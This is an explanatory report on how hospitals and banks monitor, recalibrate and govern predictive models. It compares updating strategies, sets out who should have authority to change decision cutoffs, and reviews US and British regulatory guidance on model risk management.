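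In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested several updating schedules on 10,948 US lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. The original model predicted death within a year and was built on data from 2007 to 2009, when 17.8% of patients died within a year, compared with 13.2% later. The table shows the results of quarterly updates based on the latest quarter's data. A lower Brier score is better, and the ideal calibration slope is 1.

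| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| Recalibrate the intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| Use statistical tests to choose whether and how to update | 12 | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Refit the whole model | 24 | 0.118 | 0.02 |

Recalibrating the model helped, but refitting it gave a Brier score no better than leaving it unchanged and made the calibration slope much worse. An average quarter had only about 60 deaths nationwide, too few to estimate the model's 15 parameters reliably. When each refit used two years of data, the Brier score improved to 0.113 and the slope to 0.76. The model was weak in any case, since predicting a 13.2% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.115.

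The quarterly updates also used information that nobody would have had at the time. The researchers updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a hospital would have had to wait a year to learn who survived.

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) avoided this mistake in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* by building the delay into their test. They developed a model of 28-day survival for COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital group in the New York area, using data from the first weeks of the pandemic. They tested it on 25,677 later patients at 12 hospitals. The software recalibrated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk among the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 3 percentage points.

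Without updates, the average gap was 11.9 percentage points. Over a wide range of risk thresholds, using the model would have led to worse decisions than the best policy of treating all patients alike. Recalibrating the slope and intercept reduced the gap to 1.6 points, and recalibrating the intercept alone reduced it to 2.1. The AUROC was about 0.76 with or without updates.

This is strong evidence against waiting for a full explanation. Mortality had fallen from 23% in the early data to 11%, and the software could correct for most of that drop without an estimate of how much was due to new treatments, vaccines or virus variants. But Northwell's doctors had been using a version of the calculator to decide on care, so some of the later outcomes may reflect its use. The method also needs many patients, and a single average-sized Northwell hospital would have taken nearly two years to reach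 2,000.

The best way to update a model depends on the data. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated a model over five quarters in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*. When the event rate rose from 5% a year to 8% or fell to 2%, every updating method gave better calibration than leaving the model alone, and repeated updates did better than a single one. In real British data on COVID-19 deaths, which were rare, no method was clearly best.

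The best interval between updates varies too. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared nine retraining schedules using 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model adds up children's chances of admission to predict how many beds the hospital will need that day. On average it was off by 7.7 beds without retraining, 4.1 with yearly retraining, 2.7 with monthly and 2.6 with weekly. The difference between monthly and weekly could easily be due to chance.

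Retraining every six months worked as well as retraining every quarter at a general hospital in the same region, according to *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). Errors still grew over the years, possibly because each retraining used all earlier data, which gave recent changes little weight.

Bed forecasting is an unusually safe use of automatic retraining. The hospital knows within hours or days whether it admitted a child, a fifth of visits end in admission, and the forecast is not meant to influence decisions about individual children. A sepsis alert predicts a rarer outcome and is meant to change it.

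An institution can update its model when an alarm detects a shift in the data, instead of on a schedule. Subasri and colleagues found that this improved their model of hospital deaths during the pandemic. They consider it impractical to wait for outcomes before detecting a problem, and their alarm works without them. The update it triggers still needs outcomes, however, so a false alarm can lead to retraining on contaminated records.

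### Acting before the cause is known

Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that investigating causes takes expertise, good data and time, but argue that even a partial understanding is useful. In an emergency, a hospital can check some causes within a day. It can find out whether a vendor or laboratory has changed anything, whether more input values are missing, whether the rise in alerts comes from one ward or all of them, and whether doctors are ordering different tests. Learning how a new disease has changed the risk associated with a fever takes longer.

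*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that pathology departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance. Crossing one would lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, if patients may be in danger, a temporary suspension. Every update would come with a plan for restoring the previous version, and departments would consider retraining only after investigating why the threshold was crossed.

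Pausing the system is quick, but it loses the correct flags along with the false ones. In the worked example of 100,000 cases, a fall in prevalence to 0.5% reduces precision to 7%, and staff might want to turn the system off. But if a miss is 18 times as bad as a false flag, a pause would raise total harm from about 6,800 units to 9,000, while raising the cutoff to restore the original risk level would reduce it to about 4,900. A pause makes more sense if staff are too busy to answer the flags, as nurses at Michigan reported, or if the scores no longer rank patients usefully.

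A provisional cutoff is easier to undo than a recalibrated model because it doesn't change the scores. It can still be wrong if the hospital has misjudged the cause, so it should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. The Manila tuberculosis programme reconsidered its early cutoff change once it had months of test results.

Either measure can also provide data that the hospital can't collect during normal use. If the software keeps scoring patients during a pause without showing anyone the results, their outcomes show the risk at each score when the model doesn't influence care. Raising the cutoff provides the same information for patients who score between the old cutoff and the new one. The hospital can then recalibrate using data from those patients, though the risks may be different after the emergency.

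## Who monitors in practice, and who should hold the authority to retune

A provisional cutoff or a pause helps only if somebody notices the problem and has permission to act. Surveys of US hospitals and British financial firms give a rough idea of how many check their models, but much less information about who may change a cutoff.

### Checks in US hospitals

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys hospitals about their information technology. In the survey, as described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals report what share of their predictive models they have evaluated with their own data, for accuracy, for bias and after launch.

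Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals had checked accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives similar figures for 2023 and higher ones for 2024, when 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Only 58% had evaluated or monitored them after launch, a question the survey first included that year.

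Including hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models raises the 2024 shares to 82% for accuracy checks and 79% for checks after launch.

The accuracy question doesn't specify when the check was done, so it is only a rough measure of testing before launch. The question about the period after launch covers "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model once, a month after installing it, could answer yes. The share of hospitals that keep monitoring most of their models is probably below 58%. Another 18% of respondents did not know whether anyone had checked the models after launch, although the survey is meant for whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology.

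The table shows the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2024, among those that used any.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy on local data | Evaluation or monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 53% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |

Belonging to a system makes more difference than size to whether a hospital checks accuracy. The gap between system and independent hospitals is also growing. In one year, the share that checked accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. A system can employ one team for all its hospitals, so dozens of the survey's positive answers may reflect the work of a single team.

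Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models, or had higher profit margins, were also more likely to test models locally. But most hospitals buy their models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 79% in the 2023 data used models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Nong and colleagues suggest, though the hospitals did not give these reasons themselves, that some skip evaluation because it costs money, they lack the skills or they think nobody requires it.

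The hospitals reported all the figures themselves, and about half of those surveyed responded in 2024. The figures also cover models for billing and scheduling, where a wrong cutoff does less harm than in a sepsis alert.

### Checks in British financial firms

The latest survey of British firms is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers and other firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version. Of these 105, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

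The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), seems more encouraging. Among its 118 firms, 88% of those using AI reported measures such as accuracy, precision and sensitivity for monitoring model performance. The two results are compatible, because a firm can name the measure it uses without calculating it regularly. The two editions also had different sets of respondents.

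Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that bought-in systems made up 39% of all reported systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms considered highly important to their customers, finances or decisions, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. About 7% of all systems had this rating, which works out to nearly 10% of bought-in systems and about 5% of those that firms built themselves.

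Firms know least about these purchased systems. Among respondents, 24% reported deep knowledge of them, compared with 77% for systems developed in-house, and 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54%, was applying the usual principles for managing model risk to a vendor's model. The FCA heard something similar from around 140 firms during 2025. According to MLex (2026), the regulator said it was a "challenge" for firms to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk rules.

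More than half of the systems in the 2026 survey used generative AI, so the figures describe chatbots and coding assistants as well as fraud scores. Ten large firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems. The survey is good evidence that firms understand purchased models poorly, but it can't show how many banks monitor a fraud cutoff.

### What each party knows

The correction for a new base rate and the rule for weighing harms together show which knowledge a good cutoff requires. Combining them and taking logarithms gives:

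flag if log(likelihood ratio of the score) ≥ log(harm of a false flag / harm of a miss) − log-odds of prevalence.

In the worked example, where a miss is 18 times as bad as a false flag, the right side is −2.89 + 3.89 = 1.00 at a prevalence of 2%. The institution should then flag scores that are at least 2.7 times as common among true cases as among non-cases. At a prevalence of 8%, the right side is −0.45 and the required ratio falls to 0.64.

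A vendor with results from many sites is usually best placed to estimate the left side, which describes the model. The vendor can only guess the right side, which depends on local prevalence and on how much harm each type of error does locally.

| | Vendor | Deploying institution |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | results from many sites, if customers share them; its own code and training data | outcomes, workload, new equipment, changes in testing and treatment |
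| Can change | the model, the conversion to probabilities, the default cutoff, the timing of updates | the cutoff, if the product allows it; the response to a flag; whether to use the product at all |
| Often lacks | recorded outcomes, knowledge of local changes | other sites' results, an explanation of what an update changed |

A vendor can release a software update that changes the meaning of every score without knowing which cutoffs its customers use, as some tuberculosis programmes have found. An institution can then move its cutoff without knowing that the update raised the scores.

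### Giving the vendor control

The main argument for vendor control is that vendors have more data. If a model's sensitivity is 80%, a hospital with 50 true cases a year can measure it only to within about 11 percentage points, while a vendor with data from 50 such hospitals can measure it to within 1.6. The vendor can also compare hospitals to find out why scores have risen. A rise at every hospital on the day of a release is probably due to the release, while a rise only at hospitals with a certain scanner is probably due to the scanner.

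Checking a model locally at every site would take a lot of data. If 1,000 hospitals each measured one model's sensitivity to within 5 points, they would need 246,000 true cases between them. At a prevalence of 2%, they would have to follow more than 12 million patients, and start again with each new version of the model. Many independent hospitals don't check their models at all, so giving them control could mean that nobody is in charge of the model.

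Vendors can also retune well when they have the data, as Kheiron did for the Scottish breast-screening service. But Kheiron needed thousands of the service's own examinations, and the researchers, not the company, traced the jump in recalls to an update of the X-ray machines.

Other evidence counts against relying on vendors. Epic reported a much higher AUROC for its first sepsis model than the Michigan researchers later measured. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that hundreds of hospitals were using the model before any independent evaluation. A vendor with access to data from all those hospitals could have found the problem first, but it may not look for such problems or publish them.

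A vendor's interests also differ from a hospital's. A vendor may prefer a low cutoff because a missed case may damage its reputation and it doesn't pay the nurses who answer false flags. It may prefer a high cutoff if its customers complain about too many alerts. Neither reason has much to do with the balance of harms in a particular hospital.

### Giving the institution control

The institution bears the consequences of both false flags and missed cases, so it has the better claim to decide how many false flags to accept for each additional true case found. The best example is the tuberculosis programme in Manila, whose team chose a cutoff far below the manufacturer's recommendation. The manufacturer could not have learned from other countries' data how many tests the charity was able and willing to pay for.

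Local staff can also act sooner. They know when a ward has filled with a new kind of patient or a laboratory has changed its tests, and they don't have to wait for a vendor to release an update. Michigan's pause in 2020 came within weeks of its first COVID-19 patient.

What staff see day to day is not enough to judge a model, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that clinicians meet alerts one patient at a time and so can't assess calibration across a population. Someone has to count, and some counts are much easier than others. In the worked example at 2% prevalence, the approximate requirements are:

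| Quantity to measure | Margin of error | Cases to score | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (6.5%) | 1 percentage point | 2,300 | none |
| Precision (25%) | 5 percentage points | 4,400 | for the 288 flagged cases |
| Sensitivity (80%) | 5 percentage points | 12,300 | for all cases |

A medium-sized hospital can make the first two measurements, flag rate and precision, within months, but it will usually have to take the third from a larger body of data. A hospital that retunes using only the first two can see how much work a higher cutoff would save, but not how many patients it would miss. The small unit with 450 patients a year would need about ten years to measure even precision.

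### The nine-hospital study

A study of Epic's original sepsis model bears on both arguments. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University tested the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions. The researchers say this may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other symptoms of very sick people. They suggest that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

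A higher base rate can't by itself make a model worse at ranking patients, so the mix of patients is a more plausible cause, as in the spectrum effect. Three characteristics that tend to occur together are difficult to separate with only nine hospitals. The study also covers the first two years of the pandemic, which affected some hospitals more than others.

Results for the second version of the model loosely fit the same pattern. In the comparison of four health systems, it ranked patients most accurately at the two with the lowest sepsis rates.

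The study undermines the idea that a vendor can validate a model once for every hospital, since performance varied even within one network. It also undermines the case for purely local control. A single hospital could have found that its own results were poor, but it would have needed data from the other eight to learn that the problem was common to hospitals with sicker patients. A new cutoff can't fix a model that ranks patients poorly, so that hospital needs either a better model, which it usually can't build, or permission to stop using the one it has.

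### Separating the score from the cutoff

A third arrangement divides responsibility along the two sides of the formula. The vendor is responsible for what the score means, and might promise, for example, that about 5% of patients with a stated risk of 5% will develop sepsis. The institution is responsible for the cutoff, because it decides at what risk somebody should act. Each then controls the part it knows best. A hospital that gets too many false flags can raise its cutoff if the stated risks are right, but the vendor has to correct the risks if they are wrong.

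This works well when only prevalence changes, because the vendor's error rates still hold and the institution can combine them with its own base rate. It works less well when the meaning of a score varies between sites, as it appears to have done in the nine-hospital study and did with the Swiss mammography machines. The vendor must then make its promise separately for each site or type of machine, or say where the promise doesn't apply.

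The two responsibilities also partly depend on each other. Suppose a hospital alerts staff when a patient's stated risk reaches 5%, and the vendor finds that its model has been overstating risk by half. After the vendor corrects the model, a patient whose stated risk was 6% is now at 4% and no longer triggers an alert. The correction changes which patients get care, even though the vendor did only what it promised and the hospital changed nothing. If the hospital chose 5% by weighing the harms involved, this is an improvement. If it chose 5% by trial and error, to catch most cases with a manageable number of alerts, the correction undoes that tuning, because the same cutoff now triggers fewer alerts and can miss cases it used to catch.

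The hospital therefore needs to know about such corrections before they take effect, and should tie its cutoff to a specific version of the score. It also has to share outcomes with the vendor, or the vendor can't know whether the promise holds at that hospital.

With those conditions, the split is the most convincing of the three arrangements, but it is not realistic for every institution. An independent hospital with no one to analyse its data can't choose a good cutoff, even if a contract makes it responsible for one. It could adopt the cutoff of a similar hospital, or let the vendor propose one if the vendor states how many false flags it expects for each case found. The hospital would then decide whether its staff can answer that many flags and whether the cases are worth it, which are questions it understands.

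### Outside monitoring services and registries

*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a third party do much of the monitoring in radiology, with the checks built into the platform through which a hospital runs all its imaging software. Nearly 700 AI-based medical products were already on the market, and building a separate monitoring system for each would be complex and expensive.

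Before launch, the hospital would test a product on its own patients and compare possible cutoffs. Afterwards, the platform would check that each image is of the right type and that the scanner's settings are within bounds. It would also track changes in the distribution of outputs, and experts could review a sample of results. The platform could have detected the Scottish software update on its first day, whichever company made the mammography software.

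Two of the proposal's four lead authors worked for deepc, a German company that sells such a platform, so they would benefit from its adoption. The proposal contains no trial. The nearest evidence is the British hospital study of two commercial chest X-ray products, which did not measure the products' accuracy.

Using an outside service also does not settle who has the authority to retune. Under the proposal, the platform would set limits for its own checks, alert the manufacturer when a result fails them and withhold that result from the doctors. These limits are a second set of cutoffs, and if one is too strict, the hospital loses correct flags even though it has not changed the product or its cutoff. Someone at the hospital has to approve these limits too, and the alerts should go to both the hospital and the manufacturer.

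A registry would instead collect scores and outcomes from many institutions, which would mainly benefit small ones. Suppose a model's average sensitivity across the registry is 80%, and true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A small hospital finds that the model flagged only 30 of its 50 true cases, or 60%. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Weighting by precision gives the hospital's own result 44% of the weight and the registry's average 56%, for a best estimate of about 71%. If the hospital had 500 cases and the same 60% result, the weight on its own data would rise to 89% and the estimate would fall to 62%.

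A small hospital would then neither dismiss its poor result nor overreact to it. But the calculation assumes that the hospital resembles the others. If it uses a machine on which the software works badly, the average will understate the problem. A registry therefore has to record equipment, software versions and the definition of a true case, and compare hospitals that are similar in these respects. It also needs some independence from vendors, since customers would use it to compare the vendors' products.

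### Who signs inside the institution

In the 2024 hospital survey, 66% of hospitals that used predictive models said a committee or task force for such models was accountable for evaluating them. Sixty percent named department heads, 56% another committee for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three quarters named more than one of these five, and 38% named at least four. Only 3% said nobody was accountable.

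Accountability for AI is similarly spread out in British financial firms. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI named executives as accountable, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business units using it. Most named at least three people or bodies.

Several people can usefully examine a model, but that doesn't establish who has the authority to change its cutoff. A hospital may have five accountable bodies, none of which thinks the decision is its own. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports that respondents, describing what their firms had learned from using models, mentioned the need for clear ownership within the business.

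There are good reasons not to leave the decision to one group. Nurses or fraud investigators know whether they can keep up with the flags, but they see only the false flags, not the missed cases. In the worked example at 0.5% prevalence, the higher cutoff described earlier would spare them about 4,000 false flags, but they wouldn't see the 100 additional patients it missed. Technical staff can estimate both numbers and check whether an update or a new machine caused the change, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether avoiding those false flags justifies missing those patients.

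That judgement suits a committee with clinical or business members, like the one that paused Michigan's sepsis alerts, but committees are slow. They also have more to do than before, because by 2025 US hospitals had adopted generative AI more widely than predictive AI (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A similar delay is possible in finance. At Bank of England discussions in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that independent risk departments were still cautious about AI and might delay its use, but they disagreed about whether this was bad (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables*, 2026).

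A committee can avoid most of the delay by approving a rule in advance instead of each change. The London breast-screening team in effect did this when it set limits on the software's recall rate and the expected number of arbitrations, then chose cutoffs to meet them. A hospital committee could fix the acceptable risk at the cutoff and let technical staff retune within a given range. Changes outside that range, or a new judgement about the harm of a miss, would go back to the committee. The head of the unit could pause the alerts immediately, and the committee would review the pause within days.

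The record of a change should contain enough for somebody else to reverse it: the score's version, the old and new cutoffs, the reason, the expected effect on flags and misses, the person who approved the change and the date of the next review. If the record omits the expected effect, staff could later blame the new cutoff for a decline that, like the one in Manila, mostly had other causes.

### Contracts

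An institution that buys a model can exercise the authority to retune it only if its contract allows. The 81% of British respondents who rely on vendors' assurances and contracts depend on terms that outsiders rarely see. Negotiating these terms seems difficult, since participants in the discussions covered by the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) complained that AI vendors still don't understand what regulated firms must comply with. The three meetings covered smaller and British-focused banks, the largest international banks, and insurers. The largest firms have their own lawyers and model experts, which puts them in a stronger negotiating position than a small hospital.

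The failures described in earlier sections suggest that three terms matter most to a customer: notice before any update that can change scores, a period in which both versions run side by side, and the right to keep or return to the old version. Customers need these terms because vendors may keep the details of an update secret and install it remotely, as with tuberculosis software. Notice without the side-by-side period is of limited use, because the cutoffs needed after an update can differ greatly between places.

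The institution needs the raw score of every case, flagged or not. If the product returns only a flag, nobody can calculate what another cutoff would have done. The records must also last until the outcomes are known, which can take months for fraud. The British monitoring service kept its raw data for 30 days, which would be too short. The vendor needs outcome data from its customers, with protections for the patients or cardholders concerned.

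Liability is harder to divide, because either side can blame the other. Epic and the Michigan researchers differed over both the cutoff and the definition of sepsis. A contract that makes the vendor liable for the score must define a true case in advance, or the vendor can always claim that the score predicts something slightly different.

A promise that the number of cases will be within 15% of the number a model predicts has to allow for chance. If the model's predicted risks add up to 200 cases among 10,000 patients, the actual number will usually fall between 173 and 227 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. For a small unit with 45 expected cases among 450 patients, the range is about 32 to 58. The 15% margin is therefore a fair test for the larger group, but an accurate model would often fail it in the small unit.

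Successful treatment can also make an accurate model seem to overestimate risk. If a contract simply compared predictions with outcomes, the vendor could be liable for complications that its model had helped to prevent. The parties can avoid this by testing the score during a silent period before launch, when the software scores patients but shows nobody the results. For later checks, they would need to agree on how to estimate how many complications the treatment prevented, or on a random group of patients whose scores stay hidden.

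## Bank rules on monitoring and changing models

Bank regulators set out how they expect a bank to monitor its models and approve changes to them. In the United States, those expectations became much looser on 17 April 2026. The three federal agencies that supervise banks, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued new guidance that day and withdrew the guidance that had applied since 2011. The new guidance is known as SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

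### What changed in April 2026

The table compares the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) with the 2011 guidance, as reproduced in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). Both versions deal with model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model's output.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | continuous, with a review of every model at least once a year | continuous, as often as the model's nature and importance require |
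| Comparing predictions with outcomes | investigate large or frequent gaps, including whether chance explains them | check that the results are reasonable, with more analysis if warranted |
| Recalibration | one of the remedies when results consistently miss the bank's limits; needs independent review | may be warranted when results persistently miss the bank's limits |
| Testing an adjusted model | compare old and adjusted versions on the same outcomes | no specific test |
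| Independent challenge | generally by people with no stake in the model's approval | by experts with enough independence and influence, whatever the organisational structure |
| Changes to code | only approved people make them, and the bank logs them all | no specific procedure |
| Documentation | detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "adequate" |
| Vendor models | monitor with the bank's own outcomes; justify any customisation; plan for losing the vendor | monitor and analyse outcomes; justify and evaluate any customisation |

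The 2011 guidance included details about changing models that the new guidance leaves out. Internal auditors were supposed to test whether staff followed the written procedure for updating models. When staff overruled a model, as American Express's risk managers did in 2020, the bank was supposed to record the reasons and track whether the results improved.

The old test of an adjusted model would be useful for cutoffs too, but it works better for lowering a fraud cutoff than for raising one. When a bank considers lowering its cutoff, it has already approved the payments that scored between the current and proposed cutoffs, so it can use later disputes to tell how many were fraudulent. If it wants to raise the cutoff, it needs a random sample like Stripe's, because it has been blocking the payments in that range.

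The definition of model risk has also narrowed, from "adverse consequences" in general in 2011 to adverse financial consequences now. A customer whose card fails at a petrol station at night may lose no money, so this harm fits the new definition less well.

### The limits of the guidance

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The FDIC had set its own threshold for the 2011 guidance at $1 billion.

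SR 26-2 is also not enforceable on its own. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance did not have the force of law either, as the agencies acknowledged in 2021, but it included no such promise. According to a footnote in SR 26-2, the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk, so a bank that never checks its fraud model could still face action if the neglect makes the bank unsafe.

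The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It still covers other AI models, including a typical fraud or credit score. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use.

### Whether moving a cutoff counts

SR 26-2 doesn't mention the score at which a bank acts. Its only thresholds are limits on how far a model's performance may decline, so whether the guidance covers moving a cutoff is a matter of interpretation.

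On one reading, the guidance does not count a cutoff as part of a model. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A fraud probability is such an estimate, but "decline the payment if the score is at least 50" is a fixed rule that staff apply afterwards. The 2011 definition made this reading harder to support because it counted the part that translates estimates into useful business information as a component of the model, and a flag seems to be that kind of information.

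Under the other reading, the cutoff is covered. The exclusion applies only to rules with no theory behind them, and a bank that weighs the cost of fraud against the cost of annoyed customers is using economic theory to set its cutoff. Model risk also arises from decisions based on a model's output, and the cutoff determines those decisions. This reading seems better, though it has the odd result that a carefully derived cutoff is more clearly covered than one picked by feel. The case for coverage is clearest when the bank has bought the model, because the bank's own cutoff can then count as a customisation to document, justify and evaluate.

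The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) gave national banks more direct guidance, listing three possible responses when a credit score's performance deteriorates: reviewing how lending strategies affect the model, actively managing the cutoff, or developing a new model. The OCC withdrew this bulletin in April 2026, together with the 2011 guidance, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

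### Money-laundering alerts

US banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government, and most large banks use software to find them. Banks rarely learn whether a transaction they reported was money laundering, so they can't calculate sensitivity and can estimate precision only from their investigators' opinions.

In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), the agencies accepted that a bank might choose more alerts in order to miss less, and that it might have to adjust its models quickly as criminals changed their methods. Banks could adopt policies that allowed smaller changes without a new validation. A simple tool that flags every transfer above a certain value was probably not a model, but the agencies still considered it prudent to review and test the thresholds of automated monitoring systems periodically.

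SR 26-2 replaced this statement too, and nothing specific to money laundering took its place, according to a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). But the manual for federal bank examiners also covers who may change the settings. Its chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the regulators' joint council, the FFIEC, says that few people should have access to the monitoring system. Changes should generally need approval from senior management or the compliance officer for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The chapter also says that managers should document their thresholds and be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks.

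The FFIEC's *BSA/AML Examination Manual Change History Log* (2026) shows that the council last edited that chapter in February 2026, only to remove references to reputation risk. Banks therefore have clearer federal instructions for changing a money-laundering threshold than for changing a fraud or credit score cutoff, although fraud and credit cutoffs affect far more ordinary customers.

### New York's Part 504

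The New York Department of Financial Services wrote Part 504, a binding regulation, after investigating banks' compliance with laws on money laundering and sanctions, according to its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*. The regulation took effect in January 2017, according to KPMG (2017), and applies to banks with a New York charter and to branches of foreign banks. It was still in the state's code in March 2025.

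The central section, 504.3, which Justia reproduces as it stood in March 2024, requires each institution to:

- document its detection scenarios and the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them;
- keep analysing whether those thresholds are still relevant;
- test the whole programme before and after putting it into use;
- have policies to ensure that changes to the programme are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited".

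Thresholds are part of the programme, so moving one changes the programme even if the software stays the same. This applies whether or not the threshold belongs to a "model". The duty to keep analysing thresholds also covers a bank's failure to update its monitoring for years while its customers and risks change, as happened at TD Bank.

Part 504 does not specify who must approve a change or how large a change needs approval, so the bank's own policies settle both. Accountability comes from an annual certification by the board or a senior officer. KPMG, which sells advice on such matters, warned that whoever signs it would face significant risk if the system or its data were faulty. Having to sign personally gives a senior person a reason to ask what changed during the year.

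Alvarez & Marsal (2017), a consulting firm, quoted a stricter clause that barred banks from changing their programmes to make up for a lack of staff to review the alerts. The 2024 text has no such clause, and the quotation may come from an earlier draft. The clause would have ruled out the usual reason for holding a flag rate constant. A bank that could review 6,500 alerts but received 11,000 would have had to hire more investigators instead of raising its threshold. Under the 2024 text, the bank can raise its threshold but must document and report the change. It must also fund the programme and employ qualified people to run it.

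Part 504 covers monitoring for money laundering and screening payments against sanctions lists. It does not cover credit scores, or fraud scores that a bank uses only to protect itself and its cardholders.

### The British principles

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. They apply to models using any technology, whether a bank builds or buys them. But they cover only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA introduced this restriction after consulting on the policy, according to its *PS6/23* (2023).

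The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* covers recalibration and approval in more detail than SR 26-2. Under these principles, a bank should decide in advance how much deterioration in a model's performance it will tolerate, and set criteria for whether to recalibrate or redevelop the model after that. It should also have a process for finding the root cause of the deterioration, a step Swaminathan and colleagues want hospitals to take before they recalibrate.

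The bank should name the committees or people with authority to approve a model, and it should set criteria for judging how much a proposed change matters. One senior manager is responsible for the whole system. Each model also has a documented owner, who must ensure that someone monitors its performance.

The PRA also covers models that recalibrate themselves. It expects banks to test material changes that build up over time by comparing the model's output before and after the changes with actual outcomes. A rule that covered only single changes could miss these. For example, if automatic updates raised a model's estimated odds of fraud by 2% a week for every case, no single update would look important, but after a year the estimated odds would be 2.8 times as high.

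When a bank adjusts a model's output by hand, it should record why it made the adjustment, the conditions for removing it, and what will trigger a review if it lasts too long. A bank would need to record all of this for an override like those at American Express.

A simple cutoff may or may not be part of a model under these principles. The British definition allows qualitative outputs, which could include a flag, and does not require the method to be complex. If a cutoff is only a fixed rule, the PRA still expects sound and clearly documented management controls for it. Either way, the bank has to keep some record of a change to the cutoff, which is not true under SR 26-2.

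The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has kept this approach. In the same month as the US change, its *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that meeting the principles is not a condition for permission to use an internal model, and left the policy otherwise unchanged.

### Arguments about the looser US approach

The agencies argue that the same practice can be right for one bank and wrong for another, because banks' models and risks differ. Orrick reports that banks had spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and that some, especially small ones, had applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than its authors intended. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. The 2011 guidance asked for a yearly review, which could just confirm earlier work, but a cautious bank could easily have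 taken this to mean a full validation.

Small banks also have a statistical case for lighter rules. At the European rate of card fraud, a bank would need outcomes for roughly 950,000 payments to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, so a small bank's yearly estimates might mostly reflect chance.

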